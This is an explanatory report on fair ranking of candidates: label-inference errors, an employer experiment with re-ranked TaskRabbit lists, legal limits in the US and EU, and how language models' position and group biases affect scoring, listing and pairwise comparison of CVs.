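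For the chess players, every re-ranking based on guessed labels was much less fair than the one based on the original labels, and one was less fair than the uncorrected ranking. In that case, the program had mistaken 15 white men and two Asian men for Hispanic men, and three Hispanic men for white men. Hispanic men ended up with a smaller share than before the correction. Among the founders, one program mistook three high-scoring Black men for Asian or white men, so the algorithm moved two low-scoring Black men to very high places to make up for the apparent shortage. The riders' lists came closer to the intended result on average, though Asian men remained under-represented with most of the programs.

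The standard measure of ranking quality hardly changed for the chess players, whether or not the re-ranking was fair, so a platform that monitors only quality would not notice unfair results. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not use inferred labels in fair ranking algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) has since proposed a method for unreliable labels. Ghosh and colleagues had criticized earlier methods of this kind for guaranteeing fairness only on average over many rankings, which may be acceptable for online dating but not for hiring.

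An auditor can measure a disparity without knowing each person's group, but a re-ranker has to know which individuals to move. If software recognises 90% of women and takes 10% of men for women, a list that is 20% women will appear to be 26% women. An auditor who knows the error rates can work back to the true figure, since (26 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0.2. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* develops more robust estimates of this kind for several attributes at once. LinkedIn does something similar for race, which only about 6% of its American members have reported. According to Behzad and colleagues, it computes race probabilities for each member, adds them up in encrypted form and discards them.

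### How employers respond

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether re-ranking candidates changes whom employers choose. They had 1,079 online workers act as employers, using candidate records from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. For each of three kinds of job, participants saw ten candidates and chose four in order of preference. Some participants saw lists of three women and seven men, and the rest saw the same lists with the sexes swapped. The shares of women given below come from the lists with three women. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, some a random order, and some a list re-ranked by DetGreedy, which put the three members of the smaller group in places 2, 4 and 6.

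| Share of women among those chosen | First choice, TaskRabbit's order | First choice, re-ranked | All four choices, TaskRabbit's order | All four choices, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking helped women in all three jobs, mostly by making them the first choice more often. Employers' choices weakened this effect but did not cancel it. After allowing for candidates' records and positions in the list, employers were less likely to pick women for moving jobs than for event staffing. In moving jobs, re-ranking raised women's share of the four choices from 11.9% to 21.6% when the two sexes had similar records, but only from 16.5% to 18.4% when the men had completed far more jobs. For event staffing, in the set where the women's records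 were better than the men's, women's share was 49.2% without re-ranking and 46.9% with it.

Part of the gain may have come from breaking up TaskRabbit's order rather than from the fairness rule. With a random order, women received 27.3% of the four choices for moving, 30.5% for event staffing and 31.3% for shopping.

Some participants applied fairness rules of their own. In a sample of longer comments, about one in eight said they had tried to balance the sexes, and some admitted to favouring one sex for one job and making up for it in another. Because such participants already do part of what the re-ranker does, an experiment with them may understate its effect on employers who try less hard to be fair. The participants were also not spending money on their hires, and they saw all ten candidates on one page. Recruiters who page through hundreds of profiles probably depend more on the order.

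### Legal limits on using the labels

A re-ranker moves people because of their group at the moment of decision, where American law is strictest. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for the vacant posts. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. Under the ruling, employers may consider the effect on different groups while they design a test, which favours Cai's approach of changing the formula.

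The Civil Rights Act of 1991 more specifically bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Putting f above e because f is a woman would fall under this ban if the list came from a hiring exam. It is less clear whether search results on a recruiting site count as a test. Behzad and colleagues note that it is uncertain how hiring law applies to digital systems, and point to *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a hiring software maker that was still pending when they wrote. For colleges, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard's admissions system makes a re-ranker that uses race almost certainly unlawful.

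Legal pressure against group-based corrections grew in 2025. In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which underlie the four-fifths test. The statute remains in force, so private plaintiffs can still sue. In June, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof in discrimination cases. A man who loses a place because of re-ranking can therefore sue on the same terms as anyone else.

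In Europe, the obstacle often comes earlier, when the labels are collected. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This ban doesn't cover sex or age, so a European college can re-rank by sex with fewer data-protection problems than by ethnicity. The EU's AI Act adds a narrow exception for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software. Their providers may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. This exception suits an audit or retraining better than a re-ranker, which needs everyone's label for every new list. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exception and postponing the high-risk rules.

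## Language models that score, list or compare candidates

A college could use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to read its applications. It could ask the model to score each one, put them all in order, or pick the better of two. Whoever writes the prompt therefore decides whether the college gets scores, a ranked list or comparison records from the same applications.

### What each prompt yields and costs

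| Prompt | Calls for n candidates | Calls for eight (files read) | Result | Repairs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each one | n | 8 (8) | Numbers, often tied | Adjusting one group's scores; any re-ranking |
| List them all | 1, if all the files fit | 1 (8) | An order without distances | Re-ranking that needs only an order, such as FA\*IR or EPIRA |
| Compare every pair in both orders | n(n − 1) | 56 (112) | Win rates, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into strengths | Fairness-Aware PageRank while recovering the order; any re-ranking afterwards |

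Each group's share of places and attention can be measured whether the prompt asks the model to score, list or compare candidates. Measuring whether exposure is proportional to merit requires numerical scores, and the zero on a model's ten-point scale is arbitrary, as it is for the applicants' marks. Measures of equal error require a true order of the candidates, which none of the prompts provides.

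Scoring is the simplest way to add a new candidate to a ranking, since it takes one more model call, but the scores are coarse. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate 10,800 invented freelancer profiles for each of 16 projects on a ten-point scale. The scores ranged only from 3 to 9, so many profiles tied, and sorting them would leave their order to some other rule, such as which file arrived first. Some ranking models avoid most ties by estimating the probability that "true", rather than "false", is the answer to whether a document is relevant, and using that probability as the score.

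Comparing every pair of 1,000 candidates in both orders takes 999,000 calls. Comparing a random sample of pairs takes far fewer, and ranking short lists takes fewer still, because ranking a list of ten orders 45 pairs at once. Haak and Schaer (2025) simulated both approaches for 1,000 texts in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*. They counted a list of ten as five calls, since it contains as much text as five pairs.

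Three rounds of lists took 1,500 calls by this count and produced an order whose correlation with the true order was 0.93. Twenty-four rounds of pairs took 12,000 calls and reached 0.92. The simulated errors depended on the texts and not on their place in the prompt, so the result may overstate how well lists work.

### Order effects

Real models often favour whichever candidate comes first, or whichever comes second. The Bradley–Terry model can include this as a position term κ:

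P(a wins when shown first) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−(λₐ − λ_b + κ)])

where λ is quality, as before. Xu and colleagues estimated κ at 1.08 for one small open model and −1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Between two equally good answers, the first would win 75% of the time with the first model and 21% with the second.

Suppose d is better than e by 0.5, so d should win 62% of the time. The table shows what happens when the college presents the pair in both orders.

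| Position term κ | d wins when shown first | d wins when shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.55 | 74% | 49% | 61% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% |

Each candidate is first half the time, so neither gains from the order in the long run. However, a strong position effect pulls the average towards 50% and hides most of d's lead. Fitting the formula avoids this. Averaging the log-odds of the two results cancels κ and gives 0.5 in every row.

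That repair fails if the model always picks the same position, because each candidate then wins half the time. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) proposes raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and repeating the question. In the paper's example, one candidate is worth 5.1 and the other 5, and being shown first adds 0.2. Without randomness, whoever is shown first wins. With random noise of up to 0.4 either way, the better candidate wins 87.5% of the time when shown first and 37.5% when shown second, for an average of 62.5%.

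They also found that the position effect varies with quality. In CV comparisons, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first of two very strong candidates but the second of two weaker ones. Using a single κ for all pairs is therefore a simplification.

Reported rates of inconsistency mix order effects with indecision, because a judge that chose at random would also give inconsistent verdicts on half the pairs when the order was reversed. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs of summaries each, and the same position won in both orders in 24% to 53% of pairs. In *LCES* (2025), which grades essays through comparisons, reversing the order changed 51.4% of one small model's verdicts on one dataset. Correcting for position raised that model's agreement with human graders only from 0.510 to 0.536, where 1 is perfect.

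Lists have order effects too, and their size varies widely. When a model ranked five answers in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the answer in each position came top between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. With 160 options, most models in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) chose heavily from the early part of the list. With eight applicants, eight prompts can put each one in every position once, which balances position but not which applicants are listed next to each other.

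### Why swapping the order leaves group bias in place

Suppose d and e are equally good, but the model lowers d's score by 1 because she is a woman. With κ at 0.55, d wins 39% of the time when shown first and 18% when shown second. The average is 28%, almost the same as the 27% that the penalty alone would produce. The position term favours whichever candidate is shown first, so averaging the two orders nearly cancels it. The penalty counts against d in both orders, so it remains in the average and looks like a real difference in quality.

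Swapping the names on the files shows the effect of a name, and this test is easier to run on a model than on human readers. A model retains nothing between separate calls, so the same model can judge both versions of a file.

### The same candidates under different prompts

No experiment seems to have measured group bias in scoring, listing and pairwise comparison on the same candidates. The closest ones cover two of the three methods.

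*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) compares pairwise choices with scores. Each of 22 models received 700 job descriptions in 70 occupations, with two machine-written CVs per job, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so that each CV appeared under both sexes and each sex appeared in both positions. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 chose women more often than men. They chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. On the log-odds scale, the position effect is about twice as large as the gender effect.

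When the same models scored the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model showed a significant gap. Rozado calls the effect negligible. But if the scores were fine enough to avoid ties, a shift of that size would put the woman first in about 53% or 54% of pairs, which is closer to the 56.9% from the forced choice than "negligible" suggests. Because the CVs were closely matched, a slight preference could decide a forced choice. It would matter less between clearly unequal candidates.

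The position effect may also hide part of the gender effect. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) describes a judge that picks the first item in 80% of cases and picks one kind of item 90% of the time in the rest. When each pair is shown in both orders, that kind wins only 58% of the time overall. By the same reasoning, position alone decided about 27% of the choices in Rozado's experiment, and women won about 59% of the rest.

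In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) changed names and activities on CVs to suggest one of five racial groups. They had five models score the CVs, then rank lists with one CV from each group. Scoring and ranking gave markedly different results for at least two of the models.

| Group suggested by the CV | GPT-4o-mini: average score | GPT-4o-mini: average place of five | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: average score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: average place of five |
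|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.38 | 3.2 | 4.32 | 3.2 |
| Black | 4.42 | 1.7 | 4.34 | 2.9 |
| Hispanic | 4.43 | 2.6 | 4.34 | 3.1 |
| Native American | 4.43 | 4.3 | 4.29 | 3.7 |
| White | 4.39 | 3.2 | 4.36 | 2.0 |

GPT-4o-mini gave Native American CVs a joint top score but usually ranked them near the bottom of lists. This is weak evidence that listing reveals hidden bias. The CVs in each list came from different originals, so some may simply have been better, and the paper doesn't describe shuffling them. If one group always came first in the prompt, an order effect would look like racial bias. The gender results also contain an error, because the average places of men and women in lists of two must add up to 3, but for GPT-4o they add up to 2.65.

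Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used all three prompts, along with pass-or-fail decisions, grades and checklists, on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. They built the CVs with known qualifications and had 15 experts check the intended order, so they had a reference order to test the models against. Scores generally separated stronger from weaker CVs better than pass-or-fail decisions did, while comparisons depended on which CV came first. The study found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or caste in any of the four models, but it measured the effect of names on scores and shortlisting, not on comparisons or lists.

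The direction of bias can also change with the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini favoured women when choosing from Rozado's pairs, but here it estimated $899 more for men.

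Part of the gap came from wording the researchers added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Names, titles and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap where their effect was clear. A salary estimate is also partly a forecast, so a model could predict lower pay for women because employers pay women less, without rating them as weaker candidates.

Tests on documents show similar variety. According to the survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), *Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?* tested language models on both lists and pairs of documents. One small model, Mistral-7B, favoured documents about men when both documents in a pair were relevant, while the other models did not.

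*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) tests six models that reorder Wikipedia articles, four by scoring them and two by listing them. Its fairness measure compares each group's share of attention in the top ten with a target, and 1 means a perfect match. The measure stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 while ranking quality ranged from 0.25 to nearly 1. The models may have preserved the imbalance in their input, or the measure may be too blunt to register changes. The study compares different models, so it can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

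Rozado and Wen et al. tested models from early 2025 or before, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Xu et al. found a strong preference for elaborate answers in cheap models and none in the best ones. Separate tests are needed to show whether group bias has faded in the same way.

### Repairing a model's ranking

Hiding the names is the easiest fix. When Rozado replaced them with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A slightly more often (52.3%), but with the labels alternated between the sexes, they chose men and women equally often. Those CVs contained no other clues to sex, but real ones may. Adding an instruction to be fair is less reliable. According to Keita and colleagues, earlier work found that simple fairness instructions failed once the prompt included realistic context.

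Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested both a re-ranking rule and a change in training. Their system finds 30 documents for a question, selects five with a trained ranking model, and gives those to a language model to answer from. For each question, a man and a woman are both correct answers. The disparity is the absolute difference between how often the system names only the man and how often it names only the woman, calculated for each topic and averaged over nine topics.

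| | Questions from the training source | Questions from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.0169 | 0.0156 |
| Gender-balanced selection of documents | 0.0193 | 0.0112 |
| Separate training for each topic | 0.0083 | 0.0094 |

The training used pairs of documents and a Bradley–Terry loss, which rewarded the ranking model for preferring documents that led to the under-named sex. This training cut the disparity by 51% and 40% without lowering accuracy. Training a single ranking model for all topics did not help, because some topics favoured men and others favoured women.

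The balanced selection, a version of LinkedIn's method, made the answers less even on one set of questions and more even on the other. Park and colleagues suggest that on the first set it mostly swapped documents about people other than the two candidates. These results don't show that re-ranking fails to balance the documents, because the test measures only the answers, which can stay uneven even when the documents are balanced.

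Comparable tests on CVs ranked by a general-purpose language model are hard to find. The college could run FA\*IR or EPIRA on such a list as on any other, but they might not help, because the direction of bias is not known in advance. A minimum share for women does nothing if the model already favours them, so the college should either measure the bias first or use a rule with both minimums and maximums, as DetGreedy does.

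A model's order within a group can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to groups. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although both names suggest white American men. Swapping the names between files or removing them would correct this, but a rule about group shares would not, nor would swapping the order in which the candidates are presented.

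Retraining requires access to the model's weights, which a college that rents a model usually lacks.

### Human comparisons behind the models

Human comparisons also shape language models. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, on people's choices between two answers. They then train the language model to earn high scores. Platforms such as Chatbot Arena use the same formula to rank finished models from users' votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* shows that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes can change which model comes first there, so a lead that narrow could depend on the tastes of a few people. The fitted ranking gives each answer or model one strength, averaged over everyone who voted. If groups of voters want different things, the larger group counts for more, and the result does not reveal the disagreement.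 Measuring it requires a record of who made each choice, as BARP does for judges. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) proposes a benchmark for group fairness in reward models, but testing a trained reward model cannot by itself show how much the human judgements behind it differed.
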